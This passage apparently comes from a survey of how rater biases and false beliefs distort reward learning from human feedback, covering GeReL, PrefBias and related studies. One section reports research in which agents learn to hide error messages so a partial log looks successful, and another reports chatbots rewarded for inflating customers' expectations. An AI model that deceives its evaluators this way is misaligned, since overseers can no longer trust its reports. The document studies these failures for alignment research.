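*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies the peak-end rule to people who step in to correct a robot. It assumes that the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to some moment and then worsen until the person intervenes, and its algorithm estimates that moment. Like the myopic rater, this assumption is a hypothesis about people who watch robots, borrowed from research on other experiences.

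### Short clips

A short clip can leave out later consequences without misleading the learner. Suppose a delivery robot spends five steps recharging, with a penalty of 1 per step, and so avoids a breakdown much later that would carry a penalty of 20. No clip is long enough to show both. If the rater judges each clip only by what is in it, she marks recharging down by 5 and breakdowns down by 20. The learner can then use reinforcement learning to find that recharging gives a higher total reward.

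The learned reward will be wrong if the person comparing clips incorrectly guesses what happens after a clip ends. She may mistake the robot's recharging pause for a fault and expect it to reduce the reward by another 30. The learner then fits a total reward of −35 for recharging, and the robot runs until its battery is empty. The robot also does this if no clip shows a breakdown, because the learner then has data only on the −5 for recharging.

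*SP3O* (2026) analyses the choice of clip length mathematically. In its model, the rater judges a clip of L steps by its bootstrapped return, in which her estimate of the future is weighted by γ^(L−1). Her error in that estimate counts in full for a single step, but with γ = 0.99 a 50-step clip reduces it to 61%. Longer clips also take more of the rater's time, so she compares fewer pairs and the resulting estimates are noisier. If she can watch 1,000 steps in total, she can compare 500 pairs of single steps but only ten pairs of 50-step clips. The best length balances this noise against the error in her estimate of the future.

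In simulations by Knox and colleagues with clips of 1 to 20 steps, longer clips improved the learned policy considerably in one test and only slightly or not at all in others. Christiano and colleagues found that, with human raters, longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Raters needed a while to understand the situation in short clips, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which answering time grew in proportion to the clip. Their results show how to use raters' time well, but not how clip length changes which behaviour raters choose.

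An agent may also be able to influence the rater's guess about the future. *RLHS* (2025) considers chatbots that advise customers, who give feedback before they learn whether the advice was good. Training on this feedback rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not it meets them. The paper proposes simulating the outcome and asking for feedback only after the evaluator has seen it.

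### Parts of the state that the rater cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies a rater who sees only some of what happened. She infers a belief about the full sequence of states and scores the trajectory by its expected return under that belief. She errs about which states occurred, though she may be right about how actions change them. The learner assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good each trajectory looks to her, and the agent maximises that.

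In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software and the rater reads only a log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the log contains nothing about the second installation, the agent either hid a failure or never tried.

Suppose a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0, and half of all attempts succeed. An open attempt is then worth ½ · 6 + ½ · (−5) = 0.5 on average, and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth ½ · 6 + ½ · (−6) = 0. A rater who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt scores it at −3. Suppressing errors therefore seems to her to be worth ½ · 6 + ½ · (−3) = 1.5, so the agent learns to do it. A more suspicious rater, who thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than five times in six, would score it below −5, and the agent would do better to let her see the error.

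Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so the rater suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long log to prove that it did the work, although the rater would rather not read one.

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing a policy with a truly optimal one. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if it looks better to the rater and makes her overestimate trajectories by more on average. It shows "overjustification" if it reduces her average underestimate but earns a lower true return. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to any truly optimal policy that does not look optimal.

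They also tested a learner that knew the rater's belief. With a simulated rater, this learner found the optimal policy in three of four cases, while the standard learner found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's answers in that case did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same with or without error suppression, so the learner can infer only an average of the two values from the rater's answers. When the answers do contain enough information, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned return. Using this method would still require finding out what each rater believes.

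There is much less evidence from people. In *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023), participants judged the paths of robots moving among people in four scenes. When they rated each path separately and could see the collisions, the paths from the study's own method scored at or near the top in every scene. When they ranked all the paths from a video that did not mark collisions, these paths lost first place in two scenes. The missing collision information or the change from rating to ranking may explain this.

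### The order of the clips and the wording of the question

Some raters may favour whichever clip they see first. Suppose this adds 0.5 to the first clip's score. If the system always shows the older behaviour first, people will choose it over an equally good newer one 62% of the time. The learner will then give the older behaviour a reward 0.5 higher, and the agent will stick with it. Showing the clips in random order largely solves the problem. If the true difference between two behaviours' scores is 1, the learner then estimates about 0.94, so the ranking is still correct.

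The evidence that people have an order bias is mixed. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants gave the first robot they saw an average of 3.86 and the second 3.35, but the study was not designed to test for order effects and lists order as a possible confounder. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) tested for order effects when students compared each other's projects and found no significant preference for earlier or later ones. Order can also affect automated judges. *Event2Reward* (2026) trained a model to tell successful robot trajectories from failed ones, and the model was right 99.3% of the time when the successful one came second and 92.6% when it came first.

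The best evidence on how presentation affects comparisons comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The researchers taught participants the reward function of a delivery game and randomly assigned them to different versions of the comparison task. In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use these numbers, but their answers followed the displayed quantity more closely than the control group's did (p < 0.01 for both).

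In another experiment, with ten people in each group, training participants to judge by partial return or by regret also shifted their answers. In a different game, only the partial return training still had an effect, and the researchers suspect that the participants trained to judge by regret were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some preference models in some settings.

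People who have learned the same reward can therefore give different answers depending on the interface. If the interface leads them to judge decisions but the learning algorithm assumes they add up rewards, it fits a reward function to answers that reflect regret. Explicable policy search also depends on how the question is worded, because people need to say which clip they expected, not which they liked. These experiments tried to shift people between judging by partial return, regret and a related measure, so they don't show how well people can separate what they expect from what they like.

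*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found large framing effects in ratings of text. Annotators had rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. When the same annotator rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

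The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so these inconsistencies did not simply cancel out, though the difference doesn't show which half was right. The result may not carry over to trajectories, since Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than judging something abstract.

### Several raters, one reward

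Most systems pool several people's answers and fit one reward to all of them. If these people want different things, that reward can be wrong for many of them even if nobody made a mistake.

Suppose a robot can pass someone in a corridor fast, pass her slowly, or stop and let her go by. Six raters in ten prefer fast to slow and slow to stopping. The other four prefer slow to stopping and stopping to fast. If every pair comes up equally often, slow wins 70% of its comparisons, fast 60% and stopping 20%. The learner gives slow the highest reward and the robot always passes slowly, although most raters prefer fast. Without clips of stopping, fast would have received the highest reward.

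*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, in general, a Bradley–Terry learner without data on who gave which answer ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that this result applies to a learner with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. Real learners are trained on a small sample of pairs and have to generalise to the rest.

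Borda count often produces a compromise such as a slow pass, which may be sensible. But the outcome depends on which clips are in the pool, and that is unrelated to what the raters want. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd-sourced labels may contain several conflicting preferences that its algorithms, designed for a single annotator, have difficulty capturing.

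Raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. One may take "better" to mean faster and another to mean safer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a question cannot detect this, because each rater applies her own interpretation consistently. When raters disagree for this reason, the designer should clarify the question before balancing their values.

### Simulated raters with built-in errors

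Real raters are slow, and nobody knows their true reward function, so in 2021 Lee and colleagues built the *B-Pref* benchmark around six simulated "teachers" that all calculate their answers from a known reward.

| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with the higher total reward | No errors |
| Stoc | Chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula | Scale factor β = 1 |
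| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but sometimes gives the opposite answer | 10% of answers |
| Myopic | Answers like Oracle, but gives later steps more weight | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips have a low total | Threshold is 10% of the agent's current average for a clip of that length |
| Equal | Calls two clips equally good if their totals are close | Same threshold |

Lee and colleagues tested *PEBBLE* and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. They show the size of the drops only in charts, without figures, and do not discuss how much harm Myopic did. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal produced better results than Oracle. Training on softened labels, a standard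 defence against wrong answers, hardly helped with Mistake.

Only Myopic has a bias in the sense used here. Stoc and Mistake only add noise, and Skip and Equal only withhold or soften answers. None of the teachers has a false belief about the dynamics or a restricted view of the state. A method can therefore do well on most of the benchmark even if it can't handle a biased person.

*RIME* (2024) later used these definitions to develop a method for noisy preferences, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapted them to yes-or-no judgements of single clips. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) started from human answers but tested robustness by randomly flipping 10%, 20% or 40% of them.

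Real answers can differ considerably from these simulations. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the engineered reward on two tasks in which a robot hand handles a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons on one task and 55% on the other. Random labels would contradict it only about half the time. So although the paper calls the disagreement noise, people were leaning against the engineered reward, unless the excess is due to chance, which is more plausible for the 55%.

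People who prefer the clip with the lower total reward may have good reasons. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. If people care about clumsiness and the designer's reward ignores it, the labels are a better guide to r_H than that reward.

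Most recent studies with human raters are small and compare learning algorithms instead of testing for bias. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people made 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. *CRED* (2026) had 25 participants make six comparisons per task and checked the learned rewards against a known one. In *STAIR* (2025) and *S-EPOA* (2024), the researchers labelled the clips themselves. They knew the tasks well, so they probably made fewer errors than ordinary observers would.

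### Do comparisons carry less bias than ratings?

Researchers often ask people for comparisons instead of scores because they expect comparisons to be more accurate. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of the theoretical advantage of comparisons depends on this assumption. The paper studies bandits, which are decision problems where each choice earns an immediate reward and has no later consequences.

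In their model, a person with a biased sense of scale turns a true reward r into an average rating h̄(r). For example, h̄(r) = r² on a scale from 0 to 1 describes someone who is harsh towards poor options. She rates options worth 0.1 and 0.2 at 0.01 and 0.04 on average, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. The bias must preserve the ranking, so a better option always gets a higher average rating.

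If comparisons follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, the learner's shortfall from the best policy decreases as 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. If ratings are distorted by squaring, it can decrease as slowly as 1/n^(1/4). Halving the shortfall would then take about four times as many comparisons, or up to about sixteen times as many ratings. But this calculation assumes that people are biased when they rate but not when they compare.

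Ji and colleagues therefore put the same bias into the comparisons:

P(first) = exp(h̄(r₁)) / (exp(h̄(r₁)) + exp(h̄(r₂)))

For the options worth 0.1 and 0.2, the person's chance of choosing the better one drops from 52.5% to 50.75%, so the learner needs roughly eleven times as many comparisons to detect the smaller lead.

For a problem with one state and two actions, they prove that

n_rate / n_pref < 0.25 · σ²

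where n_rate and n_pref are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better action with the same confidence, and σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings need fewer answers whenever σ² is 4 or less. Since average ratings lie between 0 and 1, this includes noise with a standard deviation twice as large as the whole scale. With equal bias, then, comparisons lose their advantage. They also contain less information, because they reveal which option is better but not by how much.

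Ji and colleagues conclude that people are probably less biased when they compare than when they rate, because comparisons work well in practice. This inference is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's bias. The theorem also does not cover trajectories, where a person has to weigh many steps and may misjudge what follows.

The assumption that bias preserves the ranking is also strong. If it holds, biased comparisons only increase the number of answers the learner needs. But the myopic rater who chooses the jolted cup and the rater who scores a hidden failure above a visible one both reverse the ranking. In such cases the learner settles on the wrong policy no matter how many answers it collects.

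## Can the agent infer the false belief together with the reward?

A learner can try to correct for a false belief, which collecting more answers does not do, by treating T_H as a second unknown and estimating it from the same answers as the reward. It can then infer that the observer who avoided the ice expected a fall, without adding a penalty on ice to her reward function. The agent can plan with that reward function and the true dynamics, and cross the ice. This works only if an expected fall explains the answers better than a dislike of ice does, which is not guaranteed.

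### Two unknowns in a demonstration

Early work on this problem used demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a record of how an expert did a task. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, added the dynamics to the list of unknowns. Their method, SERD, estimates the expert's reward function, her beliefs T_H and the true dynamics T_A together. It looks for the values that make the recorded steps most probable, and the log-probability of one step is

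log π_H(a | s) + log T_A(s′ | s, a)

The first term covers the expert's choice of action a in state s, which depends on her reward function and her beliefs, T_H. The second covers the next state s′, which, given s and a, depends only on T_A.

To calculate the first term, SERD assumes that she chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she expects after it. It also uses a "soft" value for each state, the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. A state is therefore worth more if it offers several good options. If two actions are each worth 1, for example, the soft value is ln(e + e), or about 1.69. The learner can then calculate how a small change in the reward or in T_H would alter the probability of every recorded action, and it adjusts both in the direction that fits the record better.

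Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a grid based on a satellite image. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, so the simulated expert had to weigh shorter routes through the trees against longer, more reliable ones. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics only from the recorded moves. An expert who walks around a forest provides few examples of moving through it, but the detour is evidence that the forest is hard to cross.

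That inference is sound only if the expert is right about the forest. She always was in these experiments, because Herman and colleagues set T_H equal to T_A. The experiments therefore tested whether SERD could use an expert's knowledge, but not whether it could detect her mistakes.

### From ratings to a reward and a belief

Ordinary users often cannot demonstrate a task well, but they can judge how an agent does it. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) therefore estimate r_H and T_H from users' ratings. They point out that earlier work by Reddy, Dragan and Levine could recover a person's beliefs only if the reward was already known.

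One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that slips on hardwood and can get stuck there. If it cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor, an owner who doesn't know about the problem may give it an undeserved low rating. If it gets stuck in the living room and slowly cleans that room, an owner who thinks the robot is designed to clean one room at a time may give it an undeserved high rating.

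Their method, GeReL (short for "generalized reward learning"), assumes that the rater works out her expected policy π_H from r_H and T_H and then checks the agent's actions against it. For a trajectory of n steps, her rating is on average

rating = top mark × [π_H(a₁ | s₁) · π_H(a₂ | s₂) · … · π_H(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

The part after the multiplication sign is the geometric mean of the probabilities that π_H gives to the agent's actions. If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71, so with a top mark of 10 the rating is about 7.1. Without the root, a long trajectory would get a low rating just for having more steps. A single action that the rater hardly ever expects sharply lowers the rating. If the 0.5 were 0.01, the rating would fall to about 1.9.

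The formula is less convincing where several actions are equally good. If an agent can go up or across first and both are ideal, π_H can assign each a probability of at most 0.5. A flawless path through such states would get no more than 5 out of 10, though most people would probably give it full marks.

T_H affects the rating only through the policy the rater expects. She rates the agent's decisions, as in the regret model, and the formula does not include whether the outcomes surprised her.

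GeReL represents its estimates of r_H and T_H as probability distributions. It describes the reward of a state as a weighted sum of given features, such as whether it is raining, and puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights. The learner estimates the mean of this Gaussian, but its spread is fixed in advance. For T_H, GeReL uses a separate Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, for each pair of a state and an action. A grid of 49 cells with four actions therefore needs 196 Dirichlet distributions. With three possible outcomes and parameters of 8, 1 and 1, a Dirichlet centres on probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Parameters of 80, 10 and 10 have the same centre but express much more certainty.

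In principle, Bayes' rule gives the exact distribution over rewards and beliefs after the learner has seen the ratings. In practice, the calculation is intractable, so GeReL uses variational inference, which searches for the Gaussian and the Dirichlets that come closest to the exact answer. It does so by maximising

average log-probability of the ratings − divergence from the priors

The average is over rewards and beliefs drawn from the current distributions. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current distributions from the priors, which the learner assumed before it saw any ratings. GeReL repeats four steps until the estimates settle.

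1. It draws samples from the current distributions. Each sample is a complete guess at r_H and T_H.
2. For each guess, it calculates the policy that the rater would expect if the guess were right. The policy is softened so that worse actions keep some probability.
3. It applies the rating formula to this policy and so predicts a rating for every trajectory that the person has rated.
4. It shifts the distributions towards the guesses that predicted the real ratings well.

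For the mean μ of the reward weights w, the shift in step 4 is proportional to the average over all guesses of

∇ log q(w) · [log p(ratings | w, T_H) + log p(w) − log q(w)]

where q is the current distribution, p(w) is the prior and ∇ is the gradient with respect to μ. The first factor is the direction in which μ has to move to make the guess w more probable. The bracket is large if the guess predicts the ratings well, is plausible under the prior and does not yet have much weight in q. The update for T_H has the same form.

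With few samples, a guess may do well by luck. GeReL therefore subtracts a quantity that averages zero but fluctuates with this luck, which makes the estimate steadier while keeping it correct on average. Step 2 takes the most computation because GeReL has to solve a new planning problem for every guess. This is practical only if there are few states.

To keep the calculation manageable, Gong and Zhang also make the distributions for r_H and T_H independent. GeReL can therefore represent uncertainty about whether the observer dislikes ice and about whether she expects a fall, but it cannot represent the conclusion that one of the two must be true, which is often all that can be inferred from her answers.

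### A rater who has the controls reversed

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a seven-by-seven grid with a good cell in one corner and a bad cell in another. The reward of every other cell depended on how close it was to these two. A simulated rater knew the rewards but believed that the action "up" moved the agent down and "down" moved it up. Whenever the agent used "up" to approach a good cell above it, the rater expected "down" and rated it lower. A learner that assumes the rater understands the controls will conclude that she wants the agent to go the other way.

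A second simulated rater believed that "up" moved the agent left, "down" moved it right, "left" moved it up and "right" moved it down. GeReL had three competitors:

- a version of SERD that Gong and Zhang adapted to ratings
- GeReL with T_H fixed at the true dynamics, so that it learned only the reward
- MaxEnt-IRL, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which also used the true dynamics and which received demonstrations of the rater's expected policy instead of ratings

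| Method | Reward error: reversed | Reward error: rotated | Belief error: reversed | Belief error: rotated | Policy error: reversed | Policy error: rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| SERD, adapted | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| GeReL without belief learning | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 1.46 | 1.43 |
| MaxEnt-IRL | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 1.68 | 1.55 |

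The reward and belief errors are distances from the true values, and the policy error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and the true π_H. The last two methods never updated T_H, so their belief error is the distance between the rater's belief and the truth. With the controls reversed, these two methods learned rewards opposite in direction to the true ones. SERD learned the right pattern of high and low rewards but flattened the differences between them, which Gong and Zhang attribute to its soft values.

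Learning the belief roughly halved GeReL's reward error. The remaining error of about 12 is large given how well GeReL predicted the rater's expected policy. This can happen because different rewards may lead to the same policy.

Reversed controls are a good test of the algorithm because ignoring them has clear consequences, but they are a less realistic example of human error. A person who saw the agent go up after the action "up" would soon notice her mistake, whereas the simulated rater's belief never changed.

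### What people believed about a coffee robot

In a test with people, Gong and Zhang used a simulated robot that buys coffee at a café and takes it to someone's office. If it rains, the robot can get wet or carry an umbrella, which may make it spill the coffee. Half of the participants saw a humanoid robot and the other half a mobile one. Both robots behaved identically in the demonstrations. In the model that they treated as true, the humanoid was less likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella.

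The researchers recruited 20 people for each robot through Amazon Mechanical Turk. As a check, they included one demonstration of random actions, which should have received the lowest rating. After excluding people who failed this check or finished in under three minutes, they had 12 left in each group. Participants rated only seven demonstrations (Gong's dissertation gives eight), so that they would have little chance to learn how the robot worked.

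Before seeing any of them, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is the robot to spill coffee while using an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People therefore expected the humanoid to spill more, the opposite of what the researchers had built into the model. Those who rated the humanoid gave it low ratings when it went through the rain without an umbrella and when it carried one in the sun. The mobile robot received fewer low ratings.

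Gong and Zhang then ran GeReL on each participant's ratings. It generally estimated that participants believed the humanoid was more likely to spill, and it found that they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. Both results match what participants had reported. Without belief learning, GeReL found that they cared more about the mobile robot getting wet.

This is the most direct evidence that the method works with human answers, but it is weak. The paper treats participants' own answers to a single question as their true preference. The groups were small, and neither difference in the table would be significant at the usual 5% level after correcting for the two questions. GeReL also had to get only the direction of two differences right, which random guessing would do one time in four.

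The second question may not measure a pure preference either. Gong's dissertation describes a fully waterproof delivery robot whose user wants it to stay under cover because she thinks rain will damage it. If participants worried about the humanoid for the same reason, their concern about wetness was a belief about the dynamics, and GeReL incorrectly assigned it to the reward.

GeReL can represent doubts about whether the robot will spill the coffee as part of T_H, but it cannot represent the imagined future policy that Dandekar and colleagues describe. GeReL assumes that the rater compares the agent with the best policy she can think of.

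### From comparisons to a reward and a belief

A drone or a walking robot has too many possible states for a separate Dirichlet in each. Gong's dissertation therefore introduces a second method, PrefBias, which works with continuous states and actions and learns from comparisons of segments. It gives a trajectory the score

score = Σ r_H(s_t, a_t) + Σ log T_H(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

and puts the scores of the two segments into the Bradley–Terry formula. The first sum is the partial return that Christiano and colleagues use. The second is the log-probability of the observed transitions according to the person's beliefs. (The full formula also includes the probability of the starting state, which cancels out if both segments start in the same place.) A segment thus loses points if the person thinks that what happened in it was unlikely.

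In GeReL, a false belief changes which actions the rater considers best. PrefBias has no planning step, so a false belief instead changes how surprising she finds the outcomes. In the ice and sand example, the rater thought the robot had an even chance of falling on the ice, so PrefBias subtracts ln 2 (about 0.7) from the safe crossing's return of 6. That leaves 5.3, compared with 2 for the sand. She would therefore choose the sand 3.5% of the time under PrefBias, compared with 99.8% under the regret model.

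Beliefs can have much more influence when the state is continuous, because every step then contributes to the second sum. Suppose an observer thinks that the robot's position after a step varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres on sand and 0.5 metres on ice. Even if each step ends where she thought most likely, the probability density there is five times lower on ice for each coordinate. With two coordinates, a step on ice scores 2 · ln 5, or about 3.2, less than a step on sand. Over five steps, the gap grows to about 16, so she will prefer the sand unless the reward for crossing the ice is much higher.

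This formula seems better suited to the question "Which did you expect?" than to "Which do you prefer?", since a person can be surprised by a safe crossing and still be pleased with it. Explicable policy search uses direct questions about expectations, but its surrogate reward does not separate r_H from T_H.

PrefBias represents both unknowns with Bayesian neural networks. In an ordinary network, each connection has a single weight. In a Bayesian one, it has a mean and a standard deviation, so the network also represents how uncertain the learner is. The reward network outputs a number for each state and action, and the belief network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. To train them, PrefBias minimises

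divergence of r_H from its prior + divergence of T_H from its prior − average log-probability of the answers

which is the GeReL objective with its sign reversed and answers in place of ratings. Like GeReL, PrefBias treats the two unknowns as independent.

The whole method runs in a loop.

1. The agent acts under its present policy and records what happens. An ordinary neural network learns from these records to predict the next state, which gives an estimate of T_A.
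2. The system selects pairs of segments from the records and asks the person to compare them.
3. PrefBias updates the reward and belief networks from her answers, using the estimate of T_A as the prior for T_H.
4. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy on the learned reward.

The last step does not use the estimate of T_H. The estimate is needed only to account for the false belief's effect on the answers, so that this effect does not end up in the reward. The resulting policy may look strange to the person who gave the answers. Gong accepts this because PrefBias is for tasks in which nobody watches the agent.

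### Which segments to show

An answer reveals little about T_H if a person with correct beliefs would have given the same one. PrefBias therefore chooses pairs on which the two answers would differ. For each candidate pair, it predicts the person's answer twice with the same learned reward, once using the estimate of T_A and once using the estimate of T_H. It then asks about the pairs with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions.

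Suppose the learner predicts that, for one pair, a person with correct beliefs would choose the first segment 90% of the time, but this person would choose it only 20% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. For a second pair, the predictions are 90% and 85%, and the divergence is about 0.01. The rule selects the first pair, and her answer will be good evidence about whether the estimated belief is right.

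Gong compared this rule with three others. One picks pairs at random. The other two draw three times as many random pairs as they need. Of these two, one keeps the pairs on which several preference models disagree most, and the other keeps those on which a single model is least certain. The new rule did only slightly better than the others. Gong suggests this is because it selects pairs that are informative about the belief but not necessarily about the reward, and PrefBias has to learn both.

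The rule also has no basis for choosing at the start if the estimate of T_H begins at its prior. That estimate is then the same as the estimate of T_A, so the two predictions agree for every pair until some answers have made the estimates differ.

### How well the agents performed

On five simulated tasks, Gong compared PrefBias with *PEBBLE*, which assumes that people judge by summed reward alone. As a reference, Gong also trained SAC directly on the true reward, which was unavailable to the other two methods. The raters were all simulated and had access to the true reward, but they held a false belief that Gong had designed for each task.

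| Task | True dynamics | Rater's belief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corridors, one icy and one sandy | The agent copes with ice but may get stuck in sand | Ice makes its movement erratic, while sand only slows it at times | PrefBias matched SAC and crossed the ice; *PEBBLE* took the sand |
| A pit near the shortest route | The agent can safely pass close to the pit | It may fall in when it gets close | PrefBias matched SAC; *PEBBLE* took a detour |
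| Lunar lander | An invisible wind blows from left to right | Only the engines move the lander | Both fell short of SAC |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Some movements include random noise | The robot moves reliably | PrefBias did much better than *PEBBLE*, but its results varied widely |
| Cheetah, a running robot | Some movements include random noise | The robot moves reliably | PrefBias came closer to SAC than *PEBBLE* did |

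In the two navigation tasks, PrefBias needed 800 comparisons to match SAC. The routes support Gong's explanation of the gap, because *PEBBLE* made exactly the detours one would expect from the raters' false beliefs. In the corridor task, *PEBBLE*'s return first rose to the level of SAC and then fell. According to Gong, the agent found the icy route while exploring and later abandoned it because of the learned reward. Someone monitoring only the learned reward would have mistaken this decline for progress.

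On the hopper and the cheetah, the rater makes the opposite kind of mistake and overestimates how reliable the robot is. When noise throws the robot off course, she sees a movement she considers nearly impossible. In the PrefBias formula, a movement that ends three of her standard deviations from where she expected lowers the score by 4.5. *PEBBLE* can account for her rejecting the segment only by assigning a low reward to whatever the robot was doing at the time. On the hopper, *PEBBLE*'s return stayed close to 0 after some early attempts.

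Gong does not explain the result on the lunar lander. The wind cancelled some pushes to the left and strengthened pushes to the right. PrefBias may have failed to learn the rater's belief that the air was still, or the task may simply have been difficult to learn from comparisons. Running *PEBBLE* with a rater who knew about the wind would have helped separate these explanations. The hopper experiment also lacks this control, so it is unclear how much of *PEBBLE*'s poor result was due to the false belief.

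Gong also did not test PrefBias with T_H fixed at the true dynamics, a test that Gong and Zhang had run on GeReL. PrefBias differs from *PEBBLE* in other ways, such as its Bayesian networks, so learning the belief may not explain the whole gap between them. The results appear as learning curves, without a table of final returns.

A larger uncertainty is whether people compare trajectories as the formula assumes. These experiments cannot settle that because they had no human raters. If the simulated raters followed the same formula as the learner, the tests also gave PrefBias an advantage it would not have with people who judge decisions.

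PrefBias, which learns two models, also took more time steps to converge than *PEBBLE*, and Gong considers such methods impractical for some real problems. The dissertation proposes one alternative, which is to neutralise the false belief without estimating T_H explicitly. Marklund and Van Roy later developed a learner that does something similar, since it needs only one number per state to capture what the person expects.

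### What the learner assumes about the belief in advance

With few answers, the estimate of T_H depends heavily on its prior. Gong chose a prior in which the person's belief is a disturbed version of the truth, so PrefBias starts by assuming she is right and moves away from that assumption when her answers provide evidence against it. The belief network has the same structure as the network that predicts the real dynamics, and PrefBias uses that network's weights as the prior means.

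On a navigation task, Gong compared this prior with one whose means were random. Starting from the estimated dynamics led to more accurate estimates of both T_H and the reward, and to a better policy. The test favoured this prior, however, because Gong had created the rater's false belief by changing part of the true dynamics. The prior may help much less for a rater whose beliefs are wrong almost everywhere, such as one who thinks the controls are reversed.

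*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates an expert's reward and T_H from demonstrations in continuous tasks. Its prior favours beliefs that would have predicted the recorded transitions. The designer sets the strength of this preference with a single number, according to how accurate the expert is likely to be. At zero the prior has no effect on T_H, and at a high value T_H has to be almost correct where the demonstrations provide data.

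A high value also made the trained agent avoid states that the expert never visited. The demonstrations contain no data on these states, so the learner is free to change T_H there, and it explains why she stayed away by making them look bad. On simulated walking robots, this caution helped the method outperform earlier ones that also learned without access to the environment. The experiments measured how well the agent performed and did not test whether the method could recover a false belief.

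A strong prior that T_H matches the recorded data can prevent the agent from inferring a false belief. Suppose the records include many safe crossings of the ice. A learner that requires T_H to agree with them can no longer explain the observer's choices by her fear of falling, so it has to put the penalty on ice back into the reward. With a weak prior, it may instead attribute a real dislike of ice to a false belief. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that without such a constraint, a high reward and a falsely optimistic belief can explain the same behaviour.

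Gong proposes learning the prior from a crowd, so that it reflects the mistakes people commonly make in a given situation. If most people think robots slip on ice, a learner could start from that belief instead of the truth. It would then need fewer answers from a typical observer, but more from someone who knows the robot is steady on ice and simply doesn't want it there.

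## When can a person's bias be told apart from what they want?

An observer who rejects clips of a robot on ice may expect it to fall, or she may just dislike ice. Her reason is identifiable if an unlimited number of such answers would single it out. In that case, the designer only has to collect enough answers. Otherwise, the designer has to add an assumption about the observer, and part of what the agent learns about her wishes then comes from the designer.

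### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The person's skill, biases and false beliefs all belong to the planner. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume the person's behaviour in every state is already known. They then ask which pairs of reward function and planner could have produced that behaviour.

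Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always output that behaviour. The observer who avoids ice may dislike it and choose well, or love it and always choose what she wants least. She may also want nothing and avoid ice out of habit. Comparing clips is behaviour too, so the same argument applies to a rater who chooses the clip with sand whatever she wants.

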